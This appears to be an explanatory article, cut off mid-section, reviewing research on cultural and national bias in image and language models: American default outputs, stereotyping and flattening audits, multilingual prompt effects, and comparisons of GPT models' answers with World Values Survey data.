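# Cultural and regional bias in language and image models: training data, default outputs and national identity

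## What is cultural bias in a language or image model?

Cultural bias in a generative AI model is a systematic tendency to treat one culture as the normal case and to leave out, simplify or misrepresent others. An image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, and a language model answers or continues a text. Both must fill in details the user leaves out. If a user asks for "a house" without saying whether it is in Ohio, Osaka or Lagos, an image model still has to show a particular house. Such a request is called an underspecified prompt, and the model's response to it is its default output. The default often looks American. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures of six countries from five open image models and found that pictures made without a country name were closest to those of the United States.

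### How the models learn

An image model learns from pairs of pictures, usually from the web, and the captions found with them. In the most common method, diffusion, developers add random noise to the pictures and train the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. After training on enough pairs, the model can gradually turn pure noise into a picture that fits a caption it wasn't trained on. What it learns about places depends on the information in the pairs, and many captions give no location. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced captions to countries in Re-LAION, a widely used collection of such pairs. In the English part of the collection, 37% of the captions for houses and 83% of those for kitchens gave no location, so a model trained on it learns what kitchens look like mostly from pictures with no stated location.

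A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it with human ratings. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers tune the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Culture can enter at both stages, through where the text comes from and through what the raters consider a good or polite answer. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned in this way, whose release paper reported a single "win rate" that combined the ratings of people with quite different preferences.

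### Which country, and how much of it

A default output can go wrong in two separate ways, and one line of elementary probability keeps them apart:

P(image | "a house") = Σ_c P(c | "a house") × P(image | "a house", c)

The left side is the probability that the prompt "a house" yields a given image. The right side is a sum over all countries c. P(c | "a house"), which we can call the country factor, is the probability that the picture shows a house in country c. P(image | "a house", c), the variety factor, describes how the probability is spread over pictures once the country is fixed. One kind of house may take nearly all of it, or many kinds may share it. The formula holds for any model by the rules of probability, provided the list of countries has an extra entry for pictures that could be from anywhere. It does not describe how an image model works, since the model does not pick a country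 and then draw.

Take an invented world with only two countries, the United States and Japan, and equally many houses in each. The model's country factor is 0.9 for the United States and 0.1 for Japan. Its American houses show a good range. Of its Japanese houses, nine in ten are old wooden buildings with curved tile roofs, although in this world such buildings make up only a fifth of Japan's houses. Here is what a hundred pictures of "a house" would contain, before and after various repairs:

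| | American houses | Japanese houses, old wooden type | Japanese houses, all other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Country factor repaired | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Variety factor repaired | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Both repaired | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Repairing only the country factor makes the cliché five times as common as before, but an auditor who only counted countries would report that the problem was solved. Repairing only the variety factor helps a user who asks for Japan by name, but a user who types "a house" still gets an American house nine times out of ten.

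Naming the country in the prompt largely removes the country factor, so researchers can study it separately from variety. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures of houses, roads, weddings and other common subjects matched their own surroundings. The average was 2.39 without a country name and 3.49 with one. In Japan it rose from 1.95 to 3.55, about the same as the 3.54 that American raters gave when the prompt named the United States. So for the two models in that study, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a good part of the mismatch came from the country factor. The ratings are much less informative about variety, because each person saw only a few pictures of each subject and judged them one at a time, and the prompts with a country name asked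 for a "typical" example.

The same distinction between how often a region appears and how varied its portrayal is applies to text. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, told a language model about an interest, such as art or museums, asked which city to visit, and collected 280 answers. Eight of the world's 22 sub-regions never came up, including Western, Central and Eastern Africa. Northern Europe appeared in 28% of the answers, and the city was London every time. Northern Africa appeared in only 3%, but with five different cities. A region that appears often can thus be portrayed with less variety than one that appears rarely. Basu and Bahl's team found the same pattern in training data. Re-LAION had more pictures linked to Norway than to Mexico, but the Norwegian ones varied less and concentrated on mountains, scenic views and bridges.

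### Flattening, stereotype, erasure and markedness

Cultural flattening means showing a culture through a narrow set of features, whatever the subject of the prompt. It is a failure of the variety factor. For example, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that commercial systems, which rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image, added wintry words even to Finnish prompts about advertising, politics and family life. Snow is appropriate in a picture of a Finnish winter, but these subjects don't call for it.

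Flattening is a property of a set of pictures, so every picture in a flattened set can be accurate. Suppose a model is asked for "an Indian festival" a hundred times and always draws Holi or Diwali, with the coloured powder and oil lamps correct. Someone checking the pictures one at a time would pass them all, even though none shows Onam, the harvest festival of Kerala, or Sarhul, a spring festival of indigenous communities in eastern India. Their absence may also hide the fact that the model can't draw them accurately. *Going PLACES* (2026) records that when testers in India asked for these festivals by name, "Onam" produced a scene of mourning and "Sarhul festival" produced people in the wrong clothes.

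For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants objected to finding headscarves in every picture of Muslim women, but not to seeing them in pictures of Eid, a religious festival.

Researchers can measure the gap between accuracy and coverage by comparing the share of generated pictures that resemble some real picture with the share of real pictures that resemble some generated one. For the 2026 caption study, Basu and Bahl's team used an early version of Stable Diffusion to make 250 pictures of each of a series of common things in each country. The first share was moderate to high, and the second was close to zero. Part of the shortfall in the second share probably has little to do with culture, because the model tended to draw close-ups, while web photographs show things in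 all kinds of settings. *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024) makes a similar distinction by scoring image models separately on cultural awareness and cultural diversity.

A stereotype is a fixed, widely recognised generalisation about a group. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, treat it as a pair made up of an identity and an attribute, such as Mexican and sombrero, French and elegant, or Bangladeshi and poor. A stereotype need not be insulting, as the French example shows. Some stereotypes cannot be shown in a picture. Their annotators agreed that 385 of the 1,994 attributes in an existing collection could be depicted.

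Urman and colleagues regard stereotyping as a subtype of flattening, since a portrayal can be narrow without being a familiar caricature. In a borderline case from the focus groups, prompts for "Indian food" and "Indian women" gave results that participants recognised as upper-caste and North Indian. A viewer in Europe might well see no cliché in these results and take them to represent India as a whole.

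Stereotypes often work through national markers, which are visible or verbal signs of a country, such as a flag, a costume or a landmark. These are hard to do without, because a user who asks for a picture of Japan may want to recognize it as Japan, and a plain concrete apartment block in Osaka could pass for one in several other countries. Making a picture recognizable can therefore conflict with showing how most people live, and no definition of cultural bias removes that conflict.

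Cultural erasure is a broader concept. Qadri and Davani's team divide it into omission, where a culture does not appear, and simplification, where only one dimension of it appears. Omission corresponds roughly to the country factor and simplification to the variety factor. But absence alone is not erasure. For example, a news summary does not erase nationality if the original article never mentioned it. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel et al., 2026) therefore requires anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things.

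Their list fits a complaint from the South Asian focus groups that the prompt "South Asian family" produced Indian-looking clothes. The target is Pakistani and Bangladeshi dress, and the object of analysis is the set of pictures. The base knowledge, which the output ought to reflect, is how families across South Asia dress. The background condition is the old habit of treating India as representative of the whole region. The alternative is a set of pictures that repeats this habit less, and the de-emphasis is how much less prominent the target is than in that alternative. Most disputes are likely to be about the alternative. For example, how far a country factor is off for pictures of "a house" can't be determined without first deciding whether they should reflect the world's population, its stock of houses, or the people who use the model.

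Markedness, a term from linguistics, is the difference in treatment between a group taken as the norm and groups that are explicitly signalled as different. English speakers say "nurse" and "male nurse", and the extra word shows that they expect a nurse to be a woman. Urman and colleagues apply the idea to countries by measuring how much a system's version of a prompt changes when the prompt names a country. In all three systems they tested, naming the United States changed it least. A request for a living room in Italy ought to produce something different from a request for a living room, so high markedness is not a fault in itself. The bias is that naming some countries changes the prompt less than naming others.

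### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

All these terms refer to cultures, but most studies measure differences between countries or languages. Of 90 papers that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed, 37 used a geographical region as a stand-in for culture, 35 a language and 17 both. In a later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), language accounts for 72.8% of papers, geography for 22.2% and everything else for 5%. Language is a poor stand-in because people who share one can differ culturally. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires asking the same question in Spanish, though they differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the resources available to them.

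A country label hides regional differences and minorities. The dataset *DIWALI* (2025) lists 8,817 things specific to Indian culture across 36 subregions. In the focus groups, a participant who belongs to the Dalits, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, reviewed pictures for the prompt "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" and found that they showed upper-caste celebrations. The pictures would have passed a test that checked only whether they looked Indian.

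Other traditions belong to more than one country. People in both India and Bangladesh wear saris, but Bangladeshi participants saw Indian patterns and draping in pictures of the garment. The label "Indian" or "Bangladeshi" leaves out what the two countries share. National labels fit diasporas no better. One participant worried that Bangladeshis who grow up abroad, being less used to telling Indian and Bangladeshi styles apart, would lose their sense of their own identity.

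AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, object on principle to treating countries as cultures, because nation-states are political constructions shaped by colonisation, migration and trade, and a culture need not stop at the border. They criticise one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". Few researchers would dispute the general point. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, read the limitations sections of 57 papers and found that in 28% of them the researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) explicitly treats each country as uniform "for analytical simplicity".

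The reasons for using countries anyway are mostly practical, since country is the unit for which data exist. The World Values Survey, the standard human benchmark for language models, reports its results by country. Researchers can use a gazetteer to match a place name in a caption to a country, whereas hardly any captions give the photographer's religion or caste. Ethnicity cannot replace country worldwide because governments record it in different ways or not at all, as Qadri and Davani's team note. That team used cities instead. Even AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several. Countries also matter because users name them in prompts, so it is worth knowing what a model does with the word "India", however many cultures India contains.

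*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared people's judgements of social situations with those of language models, and found that country explained more of the variation than age or gender did. Yet people agreed least about situations set in their own country. The two findings are compatible, since country can matter more than any other single trait and still leave most differences between individuals unexplained. Some studies use a finer unit than country. Urman and colleagues pair places with languages, so Switzerland appears three times and Finland twice. They write "context" rather than "country", partly because their list includes Palestine and Taiwan.

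When a study reports one score per country, that score can be too high or too low. If most raters come from the dominant region or class, they may inflate it by approving pictures that leave everyone else out. When raters come from across the country, someone in Kerala may give a low rating to an accurate picture of a house in Delhi because it looks nothing like their own surroundings, and this lowers the model's average.

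## What do image models show when a prompt names a country, and when it names none?

In July 2023 BuzzFeed published pictures of Barbie dolls imagined for 194 countries, generated with the commercial system Midjourney. South Sudan's Barbie carried a gun, and Germany's wore what looked like a Nazi uniform, Business Insider reported. The dolls for Qatar and Kuwait wore traditional men's clothing, and Lebanon's stood among debris, according to Middle East Eye. BuzzFeed had warned readers that the pictures revealed the biases of AI models, and it later took them down. With only one picture per country, nobody could tell whether Midjourney typically gave South Sudan's Barbie a gun or had done so by chance.

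In October, Victoria Turk of Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported on a larger test of 3,000 Midjourney pictures. The test produced 100 pictures each of a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. Most were highly stereotyped. Longreads' summary of the article, *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023), mentions men in sombreros and elderly, sage-looking men in turbans. Americans were also shown with a national marker, as the prompt "American person" mostly produced light-skinned women in front of the flag. Because most earlier work had looked only at Midjourney, Bellio tested other generators for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*. She found that some developers had made serious efforts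 to diversify the output, but every tool still fell short.

### When the prompt names a country

In these tests a journalist's eye decided what counted as a stereotype. Jha and colleagues started instead from a written collection of stereotypes about nationalities. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model, to make 15 pictures of a person from each of 135 nationalities. Annotators then saw each picture next to a list of attributes. Half of the list consisted of recorded stereotypes about that nationality, and the other half of random attributes with no such link. The annotators ticked whatever they could see in the picture, which gives a simple ratio:

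θ = (rate at which annotators ticked stereotypes) / (rate at which they ticked random attributes)

A ratio of 1 would mean that stereotypes appeared no more often than unrelated attributes. The average was about 3. Nigeria reached 27, and the ratio was infinite for Sweden, Denmark, Togo and Zimbabwe because nobody ticked any unrelated attributes. With 15 pictures per nationality, a few ticks can greatly change a country's ratio, so these values are a poor basis for ranking countries. The average is more reliable, but accurate portraits also raise it, because some of the recorded stereotypes, such as dark skin for Sudanese people, describe how many people from the country look.

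Another experiment by the same team avoids part of this problem. They asked for "a Bangladeshi person", then for a poor one, which matches the stereotype, and then for a rich one, which contradicts it. They did the same with other nationalities and attributes. They compared the pictures using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar content gets similar numbers. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain request gave pictures closer to the stereotyped set than to the contradicting set. All three Bangladeshi sets looked much alike, whereas rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different from each other. The team calls this "stereotypical pull" and found it stronger for countries of the Global South, where adding a word to the prompt often did little to make the pictures less stereotypical.

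Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked beyond portraits in *Partiality and Misconception*, generating 193,700 pictures with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose 30 countries, three from each of ten groups of culturally similar countries, and nine subjects, including food, clothing, architecture, festivals and mythical figures. For each country and subject, each model made 50 pictures from a prompt of the form "photograph of a special [subject] from [country]".

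To measure variety they computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different pictures a set contains:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between all pairs of pictures, scaled to add up to 1. Fifty copies of one picture score 1, and fifty pictures with nothing in common score 50. All three models produced the most varied pictures for the United States. Scores differed most between countries for architecture, with low scores for Iran and high ones for Denmark.

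Zhang and colleagues also counted what they call patchwork, where a model shows a subject and adds an unrelated national symbol, such as a flag printed on a shirt. Their assessors found it in 21.9% of the clothing pictures and 26.5% of the pictures of performances. Canada was the worst case, with patchwork in 47 of the 50 pictures of Canadian clothing from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In DALL·E 2, the United States had the most. Canada has no national costume that most foreigners would recognise, which may be why the model relied on the flag. Models therefore flatten rich Western countries too, at least when the prompt asks for something "special".

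A model can also fail because it has not learned what the requested object is. The same team requested images of 752 objects by name, and trained annotators rated the images from 1 to 5 against real photographs. Depending on the model, 44% to 57% of the objects averaged below 3. A request for a Tang suit, a Chinese garment, could produce an ordinary suit, and a request for "drop", a Dutch sweet, could produce drops of water.

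Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, ran a similar test on three later models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They listed 50 landmarks or buildings, 50 garments and 50 dishes for each of ten countries, and named both the object and the country in each prompt, as in "An image of plov from Azerbaijani cuisine, realistic". Three people from each country then compared a sample of the images with real photographs. For FLUX.1-dev, American and British raters consistently gave the highest scores for how well an image matched its description. The lowest averages were 2.28 out of 5 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing.

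The team attributes the gap to how much material about each country is online, but the rankings fit this explanation only loosely. China, which the team had classed as well represented, came last in all three categories for Stable Diffusion XL when raters judged overall similarity to real photographs. For architecture, Ethiopia came fifth of ten in every model, and Azerbaijan came first in one. South Korea did well on buildings and badly on food. Each country had only three raters, so one strict rater can shift a ranking. Raters also judged only their own country, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects strict raters or poor images. The results are better evidence that models get many specific objects wrong than that countries rank in a fixed order.

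Image models also make some countries look richer than others. *GeoDiv* (2026) scored pictures of everyday things for signs of affluence and upkeep. India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence score of 2.31, while Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked richest, with an average of 3.53. The difference was smaller in FLUX.1's pictures because they all looked polished. Backgrounds varied little, and water appeared in just 3.4% of pictures overall, although dense buildings stood behind the subject in 57% of the Indian pictures and only 17% of the Emirati ones. These countries differ in average income, so some difference in affluence is accurate. Showing nearly every Indian house as a poor one is harmful, but an average score cannot show whether a model does that.

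The broadest audit by number of countries, which also tests the newest image system, is *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025). Alsudais asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also known as Nano Banana Pro, for pictures of people from 206 countries and territories cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer in a park and working on a laptop. None of these activities calls for national dress. He labelled all 2,060 pictures by hand, recording whether anyone wore traditional clothing and, for the two sports, whether anyone taking part wore impractical clothing.

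Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa, 65.0% for South Asia and 53.3% for low-income countries worldwide. The share ranged across activities from 45% for cooking to 12% for laptop work. In 15.9% of the sports pictures, people wore clothes unsuited to running or playing soccer. Because there is only one picture for each combination of country, activity and model, these numbers support comparisons between regions but not claims about a single country. The data exclude South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's system blocked prompts that named them.

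### Should a picture of a country be recognisable?

A user who writes "people from Kuwait" may want to recognise Kuwait in the picture, and on this view a traditional robe is a correct response. Jha and colleagues accept much of this view. They write that whether a model should show a stereotypical attribute depends on what the picture is for, and they do not argue for removing all such attributes.

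The argument also has some arithmetic behind it. How strongly a feature signals a country depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(feature | country) / P(feature | elsewhere)

Suppose that 2% of a country's people wear a certain costume on an ordinary day, and 0.02% of people elsewhere do. The costume is 100 times as common in the country, so it is strong evidence that a picture shows that country. If half of all people wear jeans, both there and elsewhere, jeans are no evidence of the country. A model tuned to make every picture recognisable would favour distinctive features, even ones that are rare in the country, and would show the costume each time, whereas a model tuned to show ordinary life would show it in one picture out of fifty.

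Common evaluation tools also seem to favour traditional clothing. Alsudais used CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini to score how well each picture matched its prompt. When the prompt named the country, all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing. For jogging, GPT-4.1 mini gave these pictures an average of 77.8 points, against 69.1 for the rest. When he scored the same pictures against a text without the country name, ordinary clothing scored higher with ALIGN and very slightly higher with GPT-4.1 mini, while traditional clothing still scored higher with CLIP. So at least two of the models appear to associate traditional clothing with nationality. A developer who uses such scores to choose between image models could unintentionally favour those that produce more traditional clothing.

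The objection does weaken one headline number, the 28.4%. Many men in the Gulf states wear a robe on ordinary days, so a picture of a Kuwait City coffee shop full of men in robes may be accurate. Alsudais did not compare his pictures with data on what people actually wear, so the 28.4% is not an error rate. But a jogger can be recognisable as Kuwaiti without wearing a suit or ceremonial dress. A wish for recognisable pictures does not explain stereotypical pull either, because a user who types "a rich Bangladeshi person" has said exactly what the picture should show.

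A picture may need some national marker, but the marker need not be the same across a hundred pictures. A varied set would also use shop signs, number plates, street furniture or the food on a table to identify the country. Evaluators can give a model credit for being recognisable and deduct credit for overdoing the markers. *Culture in Action*, a benchmark of 576 social activities such as greeting, dining and dancing, with pictures from 16 countries, rates exaggeration separately from how well a picture fits the culture.

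### When the prompt names no country

When a prompt names no country, it doesn't ask for a recognisable nation, so the defence above no longer applies. In the 2023 rating study by Basu and colleagues, Americans gave the default pictures an average of 3.35 out of 5. Naming the United States raised that average by only 0.19 points, which is the clearest sign of an American default in the study. In Finland, naming the country raised the average by about 1.6 points. Without a country name, 25 of the 27 countries scored below 3, and Greece scored lowest at 1.94.

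The other country above 3 was India, at 3.24, and for DALL·E 2 alone it scored higher than the United States. Basu's team found no correlation between a country's score and its income per person, but a fairly strong one with its population (0.64), and suggested that populous countries may supply more of the training pictures. Raters in different countries may also use the scale differently. The sample provides little evidence about poor countries, since South Africa was the only African country in it. The researchers had approached people in 88 countries but found enough participants in only 27.

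In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo and colleagues used a method that does not depend on raters. They generated pictures of 36 subjects, such as houses, brides and grooms, farmers and snacks, with prompts that named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria, the United States or no country. They then sorted each model's pictures into groups of similar images and compared how the pictures for each country were spread across the groups. Pictures for the United States and for no country had an average similarity of 0.892, the highest of any pair, which reflects the American default. The figure was 0.888 for China and Korea and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria.

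The result hardly differed between the five models, although one of them, Qwen-Image, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. But the United States was the only Western country among the six, so a default that looked Canadian or German would probably also have come out as closest to the United States. In the older ratings, Americans gave the default pictures 3.35, while Canadians gave them 2.82, Britons 2.65 and Australians 2.26. This suggests that the default is specifically American, not just Western, at least for DALL·E 2 and the early Stable Diffusion.

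Seo's team also scored how old-fashioned the pictures looked, using versions of each subject requested as traditional, as modern and with no period given. In all five models, pictures leaned modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. Pictures of other countries showed no consistent lean overall, but they looked least modern in the subjects that people most readily use to picture a foreign place. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals tended to look traditional for most countries, but often looked modern for the United States and for prompts with no country.

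When a prompt asked for a "person" without naming a gender or place, Stable Diffusion's pictures most resembled light-skinned Western men, Ghosh and Caliskan found in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023). They used 138 prompts for front-facing photos of people, varying the gender and the continent or nationality, then compared the pictures using CLIP and checked them by eye. When prompts named a group, the model sexualised women from Latin America in particular, and also Mexican, Egyptian and Indian women.

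When a prompt names no country, its wording strongly affects which countries appear in the images. Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "photograph of a special [subject] from a country" and trained two classifiers to sort the results into ten cultural groups. The English-speaking group, which includes the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, accounted for about 24% of DALL·E 2's pictures but only about 3% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's. These results need not contradict the American default, because the words "special" and "from a country" encourage images of folk costume and old buildings, and a prompt such as "a house" includes neither phrase. The team also found that replacing "special" with "traditional" made countries with long histories appear more often.

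Across the three models, the African group appeared 47% as often as its share of world population would predict, and the South-East Asian group 16.5% as often. These figures are rough because the two classifiers often disagreed. For example, one assigned 13.6% of DALL·E 2's default pictures to the Nordic countries, and the other assigned 25.3%.

### Changing the country in an existing picture

A user who dislikes the default image can now ask many systems to edit it. Seo and colleagues tested how well this works for culture. In one experiment, they gave editing models a finished picture and a single instruction, such as "Transform this image into the Nigerian style". The models mostly kept the layout and poses, and added surface cues for the new country, such as a flag or a different range of colours. Clothes, buildings and signs changed too little or got worse. When the target was an African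 or Asian country, the people often kept their original skin tone and features.

The models also tended to turn pictures into drawings or paintings when the target country was not the United States, while American versions stayed photographic. The word "style" in the instruction may have encouraged this, but the instruction for the American versions included it too. The researchers compared the outputs of two models by eye and did not count how often each change occurred.

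The team had each model edit a picture five times in a row, each time telling it to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. Ratings by people from the countries concerned fell sharply, but the usual automatic score, which uses CLIP to measure how well picture and text match, stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who relied on the automatic score would have concluded that the edits were harmless or even helpful.

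In another test, the models edited an image of a plain green mannequin step by step, adding a background, text in the local script, a dish, clothing and finally traditional accessories. The text was often gibberish, and picture quality was lowest at the last step. Some of this decline comes from repeated editing and would probably occur with any subject. Whatever the cause, a user who tries to correct a default output risks damaging something else with each edit.

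### The same prompt in another language

All the audits above used English prompts, yet only about a fifth of the world's people speak English fluently. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested what image models produce when the language of a prompt points to one culture and its content to another, as when a user asks in Hindi for a photo of a German person. They wrote prompts for a person, a woman and a man from 171 nationalities and similar groups, hired native speakers to translate them into 13 languages, and ran all the versions on seven models.

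Their measure, the surface-over-semantics score, compares each picture with two averages:

SoS = cos(picture, average for the named culture) − cos(picture, average for the prompt language)

The cosine, written cos, measures how similar two embeddings are. The average for German culture includes pictures of Germans from prompts in every language, and the average for Hindi includes pictures of every nationality from Hindi prompts. A positive score means a picture is closer to what the prompt asked for than to what prompts in that language usually produce, and a negative score means the reverse. Three annotators from Germany, India and China judged 450 of the pictures, and the score matched their majority verdict 74% of the time.

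Six of the seven models had a negative average, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL, while AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, averaged 0.05. These averages are close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two influences nearly balance overall. The effect is concentrated in certain languages, with each of the six models following the prompt's language strongly in two to six of them. Pictures from prompts in those languages also tended to be stereotyped. A user can therefore ask for someone from one country and get a stereotype of a different culture, the one associated with the prompt's language.

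Part of the explanation may be that a model trained mostly on English extracts little from an Amharic sentence beyond the fact that it is in Amharic. Holtermann and colleagues describe earlier work consistent with this, in which replacing a single letter with a lookalike from another script could be enough to bring in features of the culture that uses the script. But models that support several languages can still show the effect, since two versions of Kandinsky, another multilingual model, also had negative averages. Friedrich and colleagues also found in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) that prompts in different languages can amplify stereotypes about men and women.

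It is unclear how far these findings apply to commercial systems, because some translate the prompt first. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen translated every prompt into English while rewriting it, whereas OpenAI's later GPT Image did so only for some. If the image model receives only English, a foreign script cannot influence it directly, and the user's language could affect the image only through the rewriting.

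### Which systems the audits cover

Most of the evidence comes from open models, which researchers can run as often as they like with fixed settings. The table lists the systems used to produce the main results.

| Audit | Systems tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of World | Midjourney | 6 countries |
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 | DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion | 27 countries |
| Ghosh and Caliskan | Stable Diffusion | 138 prompts about people |
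| Jha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 135 nationalities |
| Zhang and colleagues | DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 30 countries |
| Bayramli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | 10 countries |
| *Exposing Blindspots*, generation | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image, NextStep-1-Large | 6 countries |
| Alsudais | DALL·E 3, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 206 countries and territories |
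| Holtermann and colleagues | AltDiffusion-m9, Kandinsky 2.1 and 3, Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, FLUX.1-dev | 171 identities, 14 languages |

The most detailed studies of stereotypes and variety tested models that are now several generations old, such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their results may not hold for the systems people use in late 2026. The American default has the best support across generations, since it appears both in the 2023 ratings and in open models from 2025.

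Alsudais compared two commercial systems, the older DALL·E 3 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, using the same prompts naming countries. Gemini showed traditional clothing less often than DALL·E 3 (25.7% of pictures against 31.1%) but impractical sports clothes more often (18.2% against 13.6%). Its use of traditional clothing also depended more on the region, with a Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, of 0.50 against 0.37 for DALL·E 3. When the prompt was about cooking at home, Gemini showed traditional clothing for 19 of the 21 countries and territories in the Middle East and North Africa. Because the two systems come from different companies, the comparison cannot show whether either company's models are improving.

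## Whose values do language models express?

When a user asks a language model whether to marry the person her parents have chosen, the answer has to balance family duty against personal choice, even if she doesn't say where she lives. To find out whose values these default answers resemble, researchers give models questions from opinion surveys and compare the responses with those of people in different countries.

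### The World Values Survey and its map

Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey. Since 1981 it has covered over 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and its eighth began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Researchers testing a model released in 2026 are therefore mostly comparing it with answers people gave four to nine years earlier. Many studies add data from the European Values Study, which shares a core of questions with the larger survey. The merged dataset is called the Integrated Values Surveys.

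Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, and Christian Welzel, its vice-president, devised a chart that places each country on two axes. The chart uses only ten questions, paraphrased in the table from the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*.

| Traditional versus secular-rational values | Survival versus self-expression values |
|---|---|
| How important is God in your life? | How happy are you? |
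| Can abortion be justified? | Can homosexuality be justified? |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Can you trust most people? |
| Would greater respect for authority be a good thing? | Have you signed a petition, or might you? |
| Should children learn obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination? | Which matter most: order and stable prices, or free speech and more say in government? |

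To turn the answers into a position, researchers first put all ten on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation between people. After a rotation that makes the sums easier to interpret, the first two, PC1 and PC2, give the coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A high x means self-expression values and a high y means secular ones. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. A model's answers to the same ten questions go through the same weights, and the usual measure of bias is the straight-line distance between the two points:

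d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model and a country can share a point on the map and still differ on abortion or national pride. In its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the World Values Survey describes the shift of most societies towards secular and self-expression values as moral progress. Someone who accepts that view may regard a model in the upper right of the map as ahead of most countries, while someone who rejects it will call the model's distance from those countries bias.

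Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, review further doubts about the survey as a benchmark. They cite Alemán and Woods, who warned that the survey's value scales may not measure the same thing outside rich post-industrial democracies. The questions and published results are also very probably in models' training data, so a good score may reflect memorization of the survey rather than an ability to predict what people in a country would think about something new.

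### Where the GPT models landed

The founding study is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023). They compared five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. They asked each model the ten survey questions in English, after an instruction such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten versions of this instruction, with wordings such as "typical person" or "world citizen".

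All five models leaned towards self-expression values and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia, and both were furthest from Jordan. The models varied much more on the axis from traditional to secular values. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the world average, with no trend over time.

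Image models' default outputs look American, but where Tao and colleagues list the three countries closest to a GPT model, the United States is never among them. The models' default answers to these ten questions resemble those of northern Europe or Australia and New Zealand. Tao and colleagues name the English prompts, the training text and the values of American developers as possible causes, but their design doesn't separate these.

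They then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country. For example, the instruction now described an average person born and living in Thailand. The team repeated this for all 107 places.

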